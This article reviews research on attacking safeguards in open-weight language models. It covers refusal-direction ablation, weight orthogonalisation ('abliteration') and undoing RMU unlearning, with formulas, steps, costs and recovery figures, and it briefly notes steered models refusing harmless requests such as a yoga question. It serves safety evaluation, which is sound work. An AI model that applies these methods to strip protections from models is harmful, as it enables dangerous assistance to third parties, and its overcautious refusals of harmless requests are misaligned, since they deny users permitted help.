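# Using Internal Analyses of Safeguarded Models to Predict Adaptive Attacks

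## What a safeguard changes inside a model and how that suggests an attack

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the billions of numbers set by training. Anyone can then run the model, look inside it and change it. Open release lowers costs for users and lets academics study safety on real systems, as Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues point out in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). It also means the developer loses control of the model. A company that serves a model over the internet can filter requests and block users who abuse it, but once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can count only on protections built into the weights themselves.

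A safeguard is a change to a model meant to stop it from giving harmful help. The most common kind is refusal training, in which the developer trains the finished model to decline harmful requests. The model still has the knowledge it declines to share. Unlearning is meant to go further, by training the model until it no longer shows some chosen body of knowledge, so that a user who tricks it past its refusals finds nothing dangerous. Li, Pan and colleagues argued for this in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), where they also presented an unlearning method called RMU. A third approach is to make the released model resist fine-tuning (further training) by others. Tamirisa and colleagues, for example, simulate an attacker's training while they build the safeguard, and adjust the weights so that the protection survives it.

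The assumed attacker has unrestricted access to the weights but limited compute, because someone with a large part of the compute needed to train a model from scratch could train one without safeguards. A safeguard on an open-weight model therefore only has to take more compute to remove than the attacker has. Many safeguards were designed for less demanding settings. Li and colleagues, for example, proposed unlearning for models behind an interface, where users see outputs but cannot access the weights. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) attacked the unlearning method RMU with full access to weights and activations, and recovered most of the missing knowledge. An attacker who has the weights can also measure how the safeguard changed them, and may find a way to undo the change with little compute.

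### Activations, directions and norms

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a running vector, called the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds to it:

x(next layer) = x + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token separately. A token's activation at a given layer is the value of its vector there. Because layers add to the residual stream rather than overwrite it, what one layer writes stays available to all later layers unless something cancels it.

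A vector of a thousand numbers can be pictured as an arrow in a thousand-dimensional space, and its norm is the arrow's length. A direction is an arrow of length one, and the dot product h·r measures how much of an activation h lies along a direction r. Many researchers suspect that models represent concepts as directions, including the concept of a harmful request. They usually look for such a direction by taking a difference in means. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) averaged a model's activations over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other. An analyst who has both the original and the safeguarded model can instead run the same text through each and subtract the activations. The result points in the direction the safeguard shifted them.

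Directional ablation removes the part of an activation that lies along such a direction. For a unit vector r, it replaces h with

h′ = h − (h·r)r

A toy residual stream of two numbers might have h = (5, 0) and r = (0.6, 0.8). The dot product is 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3, so the part of h along r is 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4). Subtracting it leaves h′ = (3.2, −2.4), whose dot product with r is zero, and reduces the norm from 5 to 4. The subtraction doesn't change anything at right angles to r, which in a real model is all but one of thousands of dimensions. A milder intervention is norm clamping, which caps the length of an activation or of its part along one direction. With a cap of 1 on the part along r, the toy activation becomes (3.8, −1.6).

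Ablating a direction sets the activation's component along it to zero, which is not always a sensible value. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) notes that an ablated activation is not guaranteed to be meaningful, and one model in that study, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produced nonsense after ablation. A failed ablation is therefore fairly weak evidence that the direction was irrelevant.

### The same removal, written into the weights

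An attacker can apply the formula while the model runs, at every layer and every token. Arditi and colleagues show that a single edit to the weights has exactly the same effect. The residual stream is a sum: it starts as the token's embedding, and each layer adds the output of some matrix. If no term in the sum has a part along r, the total has none either. It is therefore enough to take every matrix W that writes to the stream and strip the part along r from each of its columns:

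W′ = W − r(rᵀW)

For any input a, W′a is then Wa with its r-part ablated. Editing the embeddings, the attention and MLP output matrices, and any output biases this way stops the model from writing r at all. When the target is refusal, the procedure is also called abliteration. It requires no gradient-based training or examples of harmful answers. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) observes that the two versions suit different attackers. Ablation at run time needs special code whenever the model runs, whereas the edited weights are an ordinary model file that one person can make and thousands can download.

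The difference between W′ and W is a matrix whose outputs all lie along r, so it has rank one. Singular value decomposition splits any matrix into pieces, each of which takes the part of the input along one direction, multiplies it by a factor and outputs the result along another direction. The factors are the singular values, and the rank is the number of nonzero singular values. An attacker with both versions of a model can subtract the original weights from the safeguarded ones and decompose the change. If the singular values were 10, 0.1 and 0.1, the safeguard would effectively be a rank-one edit with one obvious direction to remove, whereas with forty values of similar size, no single direction would stand out.

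An analyst can estimate how much of a network its safety depends on, even without the original model. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) scored the weights of two Llama-2 chat models for their importance to safe answers and, separately, to ordinary tasks. The weights that mattered only for safety made up about 3% of the total, and a similar analysis of each layer's outputs found about 2.5% of the ranks. Removing them raised the share of harmful requests that the models did not refuse from zero to over 90%, with little loss of performance on ordinary tasks. Wei and colleagues suggest using this sparsity to measure brittleness from the model itself, alongside testing with outside attacks.

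### The inference from structure to attack

More generally, if a safeguard acts through one small component, removing that component should restore the old behaviour with less work than retraining.

The idea comes partly from research on what fine-tuning does to a network. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied small models whose abilities they knew exactly because they had compiled or trained those abilities into them. One model could count how often a certain symbol occurred in a string. They fine-tuned it to count a different symbol, on data where the two counts always differed by the same amount, so the model could answer correctly by adding a constant to its old count. They call such an addition a wrapper. Pruning a few weights or neurons often removed the wrapper and restored the original ability.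 A check on a model trained on simple children's stories gave consistent results, but these are toy tasks, and counting symbols is very different from refusing to help with a weapon.

A few months later, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied a case closer to real safety training. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, they trained GPT-2 medium, a small language model, to prefer non-toxic text. Its average toxicity score on a set of provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208. They found that every parameter had barely changed and that the MLP vectors that promoted toxic words were still there. Training had shifted the residual stream slightly so that it no longer triggered them. Based on this finding, they scaled up the weights that trigger just seven of those vectors, and toxicity rose to 0.458, with no loss of fluency beyond what the safety training had already caused.

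The breadth of this safeguard complicates the inference. Lee and colleagues found the shift distributed over many vectors in many layers, but the thing it steered around was small. An analyst who looked only at how widely the training had spread its changes would have called the safeguard robust.

The requirement that an attack take less effort than retraining can also be hard to meet, because retraining often takes very little. Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned on ten examples unrelated to the hazardous questions and recovered most of what RMU had suppressed. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) likewise shows that a small amount of loosely related data can revive unlearned knowledge. A clever edit saves the attacker little work against safeguards like these, but it saves more against a defence built to withstand hundreds of steps of fine-tuning.

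### Adaptive attacks on image classifiers

Researchers working on image classifiers already had an established practice of breaking a defence by exploiting how it works. An adversarial example is an image with imperceptible changes that make a classifier mislabel it. Attackers usually find these changes by following the gradient, which measures how each pixel affects the classifier's error. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on making the gradient useless to the attacker, an effect they named obfuscated gradients.

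The effect was visible in the results for one defence, thermometer encoding, which turned each pixel value into a string of zeros and ones. Its designers reported 80% accuracy under an attack with full access to the model, but images crafted on a different model brought accuracy down to 67%. An attack with full access should do at least as well as one without it, so the full-access attack was evidently failing for some technical reason. Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding's abrupt steps with a smooth approximation when they computed gradients, and accuracy fell to 30%. They broke six of the seven defences completely and the other in part.

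They also defined an adaptive attack, in terms still used today, as one that the attacker constructs after the defence is fully specified, knowing how it works and staying within the threat model. Two years later, nearly every new defence had been tested against some attack of this kind. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, picked thirteen of these defences and circumvented all of them. Complicated defences often depended on one or two parts, and targeting those made the attack simpler and stronger. But no single strategy worked on every defence, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

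Athalye and colleagues argued that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust. This principle does not fully apply to safeguards against fine-tuning, because the defender is trying to increase the time and resources an attack requires.

### Where the inference can fail

A component can be correlated with a safeguard without implementing it. Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier on GPT-2's activations that recognised toxic comments with 94% accuracy, but this shows only that the activations contain the information. To show that the model uses it, they had to intervene and check that the output changed. The best evidence comes from both removing and adding a component, as when Arditi and colleagues suppressed refusals by removing a direction from the model's activations and caused refusals of harmless requests by adding it. Sometimes the expected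 component is missing. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* looked for a refusal direction in checkpoints made with six unlearning methods and could extract a clean one from only one of them.

Models can also have more than one internal route to the same behavior. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) reviews findings that refusal may occupy a cone of several directions, and that models represent a request's harmfulness separately from the decision to refuse it. An attack that removes one direction could leave the others working. Alternative routes can also help the attacker. When Wei and colleagues froze the safety-critical weights, fine-tuning still broke the safeguard unless the changes were minor, probably by creating a path around the frozen weights.

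What a safeguarded model writes can be a poor guide to what it knows. RMU makes a model produce gibberish on hazardous topics. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (Arditi and Chughtai, 2024) ablated the directions responsible and restored readable prose, but on one biology question the repaired model fluently denied a fact that the original had stated. A model can also lose fluency but keep knowledge. According to *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, suppressing one French-specific feature in Gemma 3 stopped it from writing French but left its comprehension of French intact.

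Finding no known weakness also proves little. Athalye and colleagues listed symptoms of obfuscated gradients, and researchers began to treat the list as a sufficient test for them. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue that the list does not cover every case, so a defense can pass the test and still have obfuscated gradients.

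### Measuring what an attack recovers

Researchers commonly measure hazardous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li and colleagues introduced. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, each with four options, so guessing scores 25%. Evaluators can count the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, which lets them score even a model that would refuse in conversation. The questions cover knowledge that is closely related to dangerous knowledge or leads up to it, because a public list of truly dangerous questions would itself be a hazard. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help, but a high-scoring model is not necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses WMDP to compare unlearning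 methods.

Raw scores are hard to compare across models that start from different levels. The recovered share puts them on one scale:

recovered share = (attacked − safeguarded) / (original − safeguarded)

Łucki and colleagues worked with Zephyr-7B, an open chat model whose score on the biology questions fell from 64.4% to 29.9% after unlearning with RMU. Ablating a single direction raised the score to 54.2%, recovering 24.3 of the 34.5 points lost, or about 70%. Ablating a separate direction at each layer raised it to 64.7%, a recovery of 101%. The same calculation works for other measures, and it gives a recovery of 102% for the attack on GPT-2's training against toxicity.

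A recovered share slightly above 100% is noise, and the noise grows as the accuracy gap between the original and safeguarded models shrinks. On the biology questions, a one-point change in accuracy changes the recovered share by about 3 points. On the cybersecurity questions, where Li and colleagues had lowered the same model's accuracy from 42.9% to 24.9%, it changes the share by almost 6 points. Interpreting the share as recovered knowledge also assumes that the attack uncovered old knowledge and taught the model nothing new. Feng, Xu and colleagues dispute this assumption for some tests in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*.

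### Questions for each case

How far a particular break supports the inference depends on its history as well as its score:

- What did the researchers observe inside the model, and in which layers or matrices?
- What attack did the observation predict? "The safeguard looks shallow" predicts almost nothing. "Removing this direction will restore the answers" can turn out false.
- Which came first? Lee and colleagues had their explanation before they had their attack. Other researchers break a safeguard with a standard tool and look inside afterwards, and an explanation found that way has not predicted anything yet.
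- How much did the attack recover, as a share of the original gap, and did the model's general abilities survive?
- What did it cost, compared with plain fine-tuning of the same model?
- Did the attacker need the original model?

The last question matters because a safeguard is much easier to find by comparing versions of the model with and without it. Łucki and colleagues used the original Zephyr to compute their directions, then developed a variant that doesn't need it. If the developer has published both versions, the comparison takes an attacker almost no effort. Releasing only the safeguarded weights prevents this direct comparison, although an attacker who can fine-tune the safeguard away may be able to build a substitute for the original.

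## Refusal training and the single refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues claimed that a single direction in a model's residual stream controls refusal. Based on this claim, they developed an attack that could undo refusal training with 320 example instructions and no further training. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the computing cost less than $5. Later researchers have challenged the claim, but the attack still works on many models.

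### Finding the direction

Chat models wrap each instruction in a fixed template, so the same few tokens always come between the user's request and the model's answer. Arditi and colleagues took activations from these tokens because the model has processed the whole request by then. At each token and layer, they computed the difference in mean activation between harmful and harmless instructions. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five such tokens, which gives 160 candidate vectors.

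They then tested every candidate on 32 more instructions of each kind. A given model tends to begin its refusals with the same word or two, such as "I cannot", so the probability of those opening tokens is a good estimate of how likely it is to refuse. They used this estimate because generating full answers would have been slow. They chose the vector whose ablation lowered this probability most on harmful instructions, subject to three conditions. Adding the vector had to make the model likely to refuse harmless instructions, ablating it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless instructions almost unchanged, and it could not come from the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might just represent the word "I".

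Searching for the direction therefore also meant searching for an attack. The difference in means produced a set of candidate directions, and trial ablations determined which one was selected. Because the direction was chosen for its success on the trial instructions, that success is weak evidence that it works more generally. A better test is whether it works on harmful requests that weren't used to select it.

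### Removing it and adding it

Arditi and colleagues tested the effect of ablating the refusal direction in 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They used JailbreakBench, a public set of 100 harmful instructions in ten categories, including fraud, malware and disinformation. The refusal score is the share of answers that contain a stock refusal phrase. The safety score is the share that Llama Guard 2, a classifier built to detect harmful content, labels safe. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all the instructions. Ablating the direction at every layer and token reduced Llama-3 8B's refusal score from 0.95 to 0.01 and its safety score from 0.97 to 0.15.

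The two scores differ because an answer can avoid refusing and still be harmless. When asked for proof that the Earth is flat, an edited Llama-3 70B explained that it is round. An answer can also contain a refusal and still be harmful. An edited Qwen 72B began one answer with a refusal and then helped anyway.

The second test added the vector to activations on harmless instructions, at the layer the vector came from. The vector's length is the distance between the mean harmful and mean harmless activations, so adding it moves a typical harmless activation to where harmful ones usually lie. The models began to refuse ordinary requests, including a question to Gemma 7B about the health benefits of yoga, which it declined on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The evidence from this test is weaker for some models. In Llama-3 70B, adding the chosen vector raised the odds of refusal on the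 trial instructions only to about even.

The direction's meaning is less clear. An edited Llama-3 8B could still recite a refusal when asked to, so the direction does not just control whether the model can produce certain words. It also seems to exist before refusal training. In four base models without any chat or safety training, harmful instructions already produced activations along the direction, while harmless ones did not. Refusal training may have connected an existing representation of harm to the act of refusing. Arditi and colleagues call it the refusal direction because of the effect of changing it, and leave open whether it represents refusal, harm or danger.

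Adversarial suffixes can also affect the refusal direction. These are strings of apparent nonsense that make a model comply when a user appends them to a harmful request. In Qwen 1.8B, one such suffix reduced activations along this direction to about the level of harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left them high. This result comes from one suffix on one small model, but it suggests that the direction matters even when nobody edits the model's internals.

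### From the direction to a weight edit

Arditi and colleagues made the removal of the refusal direction permanent by editing the matrices that write to the residual stream, a method they call weight orthogonalisation. A two-dimensional example with a single write shows how the edit matches run-time ablation. Suppose the refusal direction is r = (0.6, 0.8), the stream holds x = (4, −3), which has no component along r, and a matrix is about to add Wa = (1, 3). The sum is (5, 0), and ablating r from it gives (3.2, −2.4). The edited matrix outputs (−0.8, 0.6), and adding that to x also gives (3.2, −2.4).

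These steps require no gradients. The attacker averages activations, subtracts one average from another, tests the candidates by running the model, and multiplies matrices. Computing and selecting the direction took about five minutes for models of up to 14 billion parameters and about an hour for the largest. The attacker also doesn't need a copy of the model from before refusal training, because the method compares activations from two kinds of prompt.

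The match holds only if each matrix's output enters the stream unchanged. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) points out that this is false for several recent models, including Gemma 2, Gemma 4 and OLMo 2. These models first normalise the output and rescale each coordinate by its own factor, so a vector that was at right angles to r may no longer be. For example, if the second coordinate doubles, (−0.8, 0.6) becomes (−0.8, 1.2) and its dot product with r rises from 0 to 0.48, which puts part of the direction back into the stream. Run-time ablation avoids the problem because it acts on the stream itself.

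### Side effects

The edit did little damage to general ability. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, Llama-3 70B scored 79.9% before the edit and 79.8% after. Across the models and most of the benchmarks, the average loss was under one point. Qwen 7B was the main exception, losing 6.3 points on a set of math word problems.

However, all 13 edited models scored 1.0 to 5.9 points lower on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. Many of its questions involve conspiracy theories or stereotypes. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama-3 8B rejected the premise, but the edited version speculated about the government's motives. The direction may therefore help a model contradict its user as well as refuse.

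A second evaluation, on 159 requests from the HarmBench benchmark, showed a larger gap in the single-direction account. With Llama-2 7B's default system prompt, which instructs the model to avoid harmful content, the edited model complied with only 22.6% of requests, compared with 79.9% without the prompt. The edited Qwen 7B complied with about three quarters or more with or without a system prompt, even when Arditi and colleagues gave it Llama-2's. An attacker who has the weights can leave out the system prompt, so this offers little protection. But the Llama-2 result means that written instructions could restore much of the model's refusal after the direction was removed, so it must have had some other way to refuse.

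### What the analysis added to fine-tuning

Several groups had already shown that fine-tuning on harmful examples removes refusal, and that even harmless training data can weaken it. Arditi and colleagues ran the comparison on Llama-3 8B. To build a training set, they used Mistral 7B, a chat model that seldom refuses, to answer harmful requests. After discarding refusals and harmless answers, they had 243 examples. Fine-tuning took about ten minutes on one GPU.

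| Llama-3 8B | Refusal score | Safety score | Loss on ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.195 |
| Direction ablated | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.213 |
| Vector subtracted at one layer | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.441 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.273 |

The last column measures how badly each version predicts the unmodified model's answers to harmless instructions, so an increase means that ordinary behaviour has changed. Fine-tuning was a slightly stronger attack than ablation, which achieved about 92% of the same reduction in the safety score and changed ordinary behaviour less. Subtracting the vector worked as well as ablation on harmful requests but changed behaviour on harmless ones much more, because it pushes their activations away from where they normally lie, while ablation mostly leaves them unchanged.

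In practice, the analysis spared an attacker from collecting harmful answers and saved a few minutes of training. Arditi and colleagues say that it only "marginally lowers the bar" for attacks on open models. It contributed more scientifically, because a successful fine-tuning attack shows that a safeguard is weak but not where it is in the model. The ablation result located refusal well enough that removing a vector computed from one set of prompts switched refusal off on another set.

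### Several directions that each work

The two causal tests in the original paper show that removing or adding one direction has a large effect on refusal. Other directions might have the same effect, so the tests don't establish the title's claim that a single direction mediates refusal.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions with gradient descent. They started from a random vector, rather than averaging activations, and adjusted it until it met three goals: ablating it makes the model answer harmful requests, adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones, and ablating it leaves answers to harmless requests unchanged. On Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, the resulting vectors removed refusal about as well as the difference in means, with fewer side effects. For Gemma 2 2B, ablating the difference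 in means lowered the TruthfulQA score from 55.8 to 47.8, while ablating the optimised vector lowered it only to 51.4.

They then searched for families of such directions, called concept cones. A concept cone contains every direction formed by mixing a few orthogonal basis directions in non-negative proportions. In every model they tested, they found cones of up to five dimensions whose directions controlled refusal, though the least effective directions in a cone got worse as they added dimensions. Larger Qwen models supported more dimensions than smaller ones, possibly because their residual streams are wider.

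Ablating one direction can weaken another even when the two are at right angles. The other direction is unchanged at that point in the stream, but later layers read the altered stream and may then write less of it. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this effect, so they set a stricter standard, representational independence, which two directions meet if ablating either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged at every layer. (Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length one.) They found several directions that met this standard and controlled refusal, although each was a weaker attack than the one found before it. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four of them together removed more refusals than ablating the difference in means. Ablating several difference-in-means vectors from different layers brought no such gain.

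Whether several independent directions make refusal harder to remove depends on how they combine. If each direction could sustain refusal alone, the model would still refuse after an attacker ablated one. But ablating a single direction from the cones is often enough to stop refusal, which suggests that refusal needs many of them at once. In that case, extra directions give an attacker more targets. Removing four together works better than removing one, which points to some redundancy, at least in Gemma 2 2B. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised every direction towards the same target answers, which they had generated using the difference-in-means direction. This may have kept them from finding more distinct mechanisms.

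### Several kinds of refusal

Models also refuse requests for reasons other than harm, such as when a request is too vague, calls for abilities they lack, or treats them as human. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate difference-in-means direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, some about safety and some not. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of directions had cosine similarities of about 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly at right angles.

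When they added these directions to activations, the differences mostly disappeared. Every direction made the model refuse more harmful and more benign requests, with roughly the same trade-off between the two. The direction for requests that treat the model as human needed twice the strength of the direction for criminal requests, but at those strengths both made the model refuse nearly all harmful prompts and 66% of benign ones. The wording of the refusals still differed. One direction produced remarks about not being human, another moral judgements, and another confusion about the question.

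Joad and colleagues tested the effect of removing each direction on 227 prompts that Gemma-2-9B had refused. Removing the direction for criminal requests stopped 14% of the refusals, and removing each of the other ten stopped 4% or less. But removing a single direction computed from a mixture of prompts stopped 81%. In their main results, they attribute this figure to a mixture with equal numbers of prompts from each category, but their detailed results show that it came from short questions that the model had refused crisply. Removing directions computed from the equal mixtures stopped 46% of the refusals on average, and 74% at best.

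Two of Gemma's refusal directions came from prompts in the same collection of safety data, but one stopped 76% of refusals and the other stopped under 2%. Such a large difference within one subject suggests that some directions failed because they were poorly estimated, not necessarily because Gemma has a separate mechanism for each kind of refusal. A difference in means over 32 prompts of each kind also picks up whatever else separates the two sets, such as topic or phrasing. Joad and colleagues read all of Gemma's directions at one layer and one token position, so they may have missed places where a particular category's direction would have worked.

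Better evidence for separate components comes from the refusals that remain after a successful ablation. Ablating a direction derived from safety refusals ended all of Gemma's refusals in the tests on hate speech and crime. But it left 34% to 45% of refusals in place for requests that were incomplete, unanswerable, beyond the model's abilities or about its supposed human traits. These remaining refusals would hardly hinder an attacker seeking harmful answers, but one safety direction is clearly an incomplete account of refusal in general.

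### When a refusal becomes a deflection

All these attacks aim to stop a model from refusing, but a model that stops refusing may still not help. Khindkar and Povarova (November 2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, examined what replaces a refusal in Gemma-2-9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They switched off 250 features tied to one kind of request, rather than ablating a single direction. A language model then sorted the answers into formal refusals, deflections (which change the subject or the framing without openly refusing) and neither.

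The shift to deflection was clearest for questions about the model's own hidden instructions. Before ablation, 65% of the answers were formal refusals and 35% were deflections. Afterwards, 40% were refusals, 50% were deflections and 10% were neither. A simpler classifier based on stock phrases measured a drop in the refusal rate from 100% to 35%, which would have made the attack look like a considerable success even though the model disclosed hardly anything more than before.

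On harmful requests, by contrast, formal refusals fell from 100% to 70% when Khindkar and Povarova switched off the features at a middle layer. Most of the lost refusals were replaced by responses that neither refused nor deflected. When they did the same at a later layer, refusals fell to 75%, and deflections replaced a larger share of the lost refusals. There, the model often dropped "I cannot" and warned that the request was dangerous, still without providing what the user wanted. The percentages are rough because the experiment used one model and 20 prompts of each kind.

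They also added the harmful-content direction to the model's activations on questions about its instructions. The model still refused but gave different reasons. Words about danger and harm rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per hundred tokens. With random vectors of the same length, the rate was at most 2.16. So the direction affects how the model refuses as well as whether it does, and a count of refusal phrases can change a lot even when users get the same amount of help. This is a good reason to prefer Arditi and colleagues' safety score to their refusal score, though even the safety score doesn't test whether a harmful-looking answer would work.

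### What one direction can predict

An attacker only needs a direction whose removal makes the model answer. That direction can be one of several that work, can represent harm rather than refusal, and can leave other kinds of refusal intact. The discovery of cones and category-specific directions therefore does little to undermine the original prediction that removing a difference in means would stop refusals of harmful requests. It does undermine stronger predictions that people might draw from the same finding, such as that protecting this direction is enough to protect refusal, or that any sample of refused prompts will reveal the direction.

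In November 2026, Young tested whether the prediction still holds for new models, using five pairs of older and newer releases from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families. Each model went through the same automated search for the best edit, and a classifier then counted refusals on 972 harmful prompts that the search had not used. After direction-based edits, the difference in refusal rate between the newer and older model in a pair ranged from a decrease of 1 percentage point to an increase of 37 points. Only the increase for OLMo clearly exceeded the variation between repeated runs. The increase for Gemma came entirely from a set of requests for malicious code, and on the public benchmarks the newer model refused less than the older one.

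If newer safety training had spread refusal over more directions, an attack that doesn't depend on a direction should lose less effectiveness on newer models than direction-based edits do. Young tested one such attack, Arbitrary-Rank Ablation, which adjusts each matrix by optimisation until its outputs on harmful prompts resemble those on harmless ones. It lost less effectiveness than the direction-based edits on Gemma and OLMo but more on the larger Qwen pair, and each comparison rests on a single run. The simplest direction-based edit failed on Gemma 4 31B, which refused more often after the edit than before. This could mean that no single direction controls refusal in this model. The edit may also have failed because Gemma 4 rescales each matrix's output before it reaches the residual stream, because later layers compensated for what the edit removed, or because the estimate of the direction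 was poor.

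## RMU and circuit breakers: scrambled activations on hazardous topics

The unlearning method RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) trains a model to replace its activations on hazardous topics with a fixed vector that the developer picks at random. Anyone who knows the method therefore has a good idea of what to look for inside the model, whereas Arditi and colleagues had to search for a refusal direction because ordinary refusal training doesn't aim at one.

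### The two terms of the loss

RMU uses two collections of text. The forget set covers the knowledge the developer wants to remove, such as papers on dangerous pathogens. The retain set is ordinary text, such as Wikipedia articles. Training lowers a loss with one term for each set, which Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, write in this form:

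loss = average of ‖h − c·u‖² over the forget set + α × average of ‖h − h₀‖² over the retain set

Here h is the activation at one layer of the model in training, and h₀ is the activation of a frozen copy of the original model on the same text. The vector u is a random vector of length one, and the developer sets c and α. The first term pulls every activation on hazardous text towards the same point, c·u. The second penalises any change on ordinary text. In Zephyr-7B, h is the output of layer 7, c is 6.5, and training changes only the output matrices of the MLPs in layers 5 to 7.

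Neither term depends on what the model answers. RMU lowers test scores indirectly, because the later layers receive nearly the same input for any hazardous question. Dang and colleagues found that the RMU model's top token scores on WMDP questions were generally lower than the original model's, which fits the gibberish it writes.

### The jump at layer 8

In July 2024, Arditi and Chughtai spent a few days comparing the original Zephyr-7B with the RMU version that Li and colleagues had released. They ran both models on a handful of hazardous prompts and looked at the activations at the last token. At the start of layer 8, which receives the output of layer 7, the cosine similarity between the two models' activations fell sharply, and the norm of the RMU model's activations jumped.

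They concluded that the RMU model adds a large vector to the residual stream when the topic is hazardous and does little otherwise. They called the vector junk, and others call it noise, because it carries no information about the question. If this account is right, preventing the model from adding the vector should restore the answers. They estimated the vector as a difference in means between the two models, once for biology and once for cybersecurity, and ablated both directions together. The norms returned close to those of the original model, and the attack recovered about 71% of the lost accuracy on the biology questions and 45% on the cybersecurity questions.

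Here the explanation came before the attack, and the prediction could have failed. But the published loss had already revealed much of the explanation. The measurements also showed where the noise enters the stream, gave an estimate of its direction and, most usefully, provided evidence that much of the original activation remained beneath the noise.

Arditi and Chughtai divided RMU's effect into a shallow part, the noise that ablation removes, and a deeper part that keeps accuracy from fully recovering after ablation. Each MLP neuron responds to one direction in the residual stream and writes along another, and RMU changes only what the neurons write. Arditi and Chughtai guessed that a neuron that once contributed something useful in response to hazardous text may now contribute noise instead, so removing the noise would silence the neuron without restoring its old contribution. Their preliminary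 experiments on this idea were inconclusive.

### A separate direction for each layer

The deeper part mostly disappeared when Łucki and colleagues improved the attack by computing a separate difference in means for each layer and ablating it at that layer. The 101% recovery on the biology questions left no measurable gap for a deeper mechanism to explain. On the cybersecurity questions, the original model scored 42.6%, the RMU model 27.7% and the attacked model 41.6%, a recovery of 93%.

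Ablating directions only at layers 5, 6 and 7 fully restored performance on the biology questions, and ablating at layer 7 alone raised the score to 56.7%, closing 78% of the gap. Ablating a single direction fell short, possibly because training changed three layers, whose outputs may not all lie along one direction.

This result counts against the idea that repurposed neurons had permanently lost the knowledge. Ablation only removes part of an activation, and one direction per layer holds far too little information to contain the answers to more than a thousand biology questions, so the restored accuracy must come from knowledge still in the weights. The share of knowledge that an attack fails to recover is only an upper limit on what a safeguard has erased, because a better attack may recover more.

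### RMU compared with NPO and DPO

Łucki and colleagues ran the same attacks on two other versions of Zephyr. They trained one with negative preference optimisation (NPO), an unlearning method that makes hazardous answers less probable than in the original model. They trained the other with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of safety training, to prefer a refusal to the correct answer. Both methods act on the model's outputs and do not specify what its activations should become.

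The table gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, where the original model scored 64.4%, with the recovered share in brackets.

| Attack | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Removing a direction at each layer | 64.7% (101%) | 45.1% (45%) | 50.7% (62%) |
| Pruning selected weights | 54.0% (70%) | 40.4% (31%) | 50.4% (62%) |
| Fine-tuning on 5 forget-set examples | 62.4% (94%) | 47.4% (51%) | 57.3% (81%) |
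| Fine-tuning on 10 retain-set examples | 61.6% (92%) | 52.7% (66%) | 57.0% (80%) |
| Adding an optimised prompt prefix | 53.9% (70%) | 46.0% (47%) | 49.0% (58%) |

This pattern is what we would expect from the loss functions. RMU pulls activations towards a single point at a single layer, and removing directions undoes it completely. Removing directions only partly undoes NPO and DPO, which have no such target. Their effects also seem to be spread over more layers, since ablating a direction at any one layer of the NPO or DPO model raised accuracy to at most 38%, compared with 56.7% for layer 7 of the RMU model.

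Removing directions also affected general ability differently across the three methods. The original model scored 58.1% on MMLU, and the RMU model scored 57.1% before the attack and 57.3% after it, so an attacker gets back essentially the original model. NPO had already lowered the MMLU score to 52.1%, and the attack lowered it further to 45.6%. The DPO model's score fell from 49.7% to 46.7%. On the cybersecurity questions, ablating the NPO model at every layer reduced its MMLU score to 25.6%, about the level of guessing. Ablating a direction at layer 15 alone did less damage, but it raised the cybersecurity score only from 32.7% to 35.0%.

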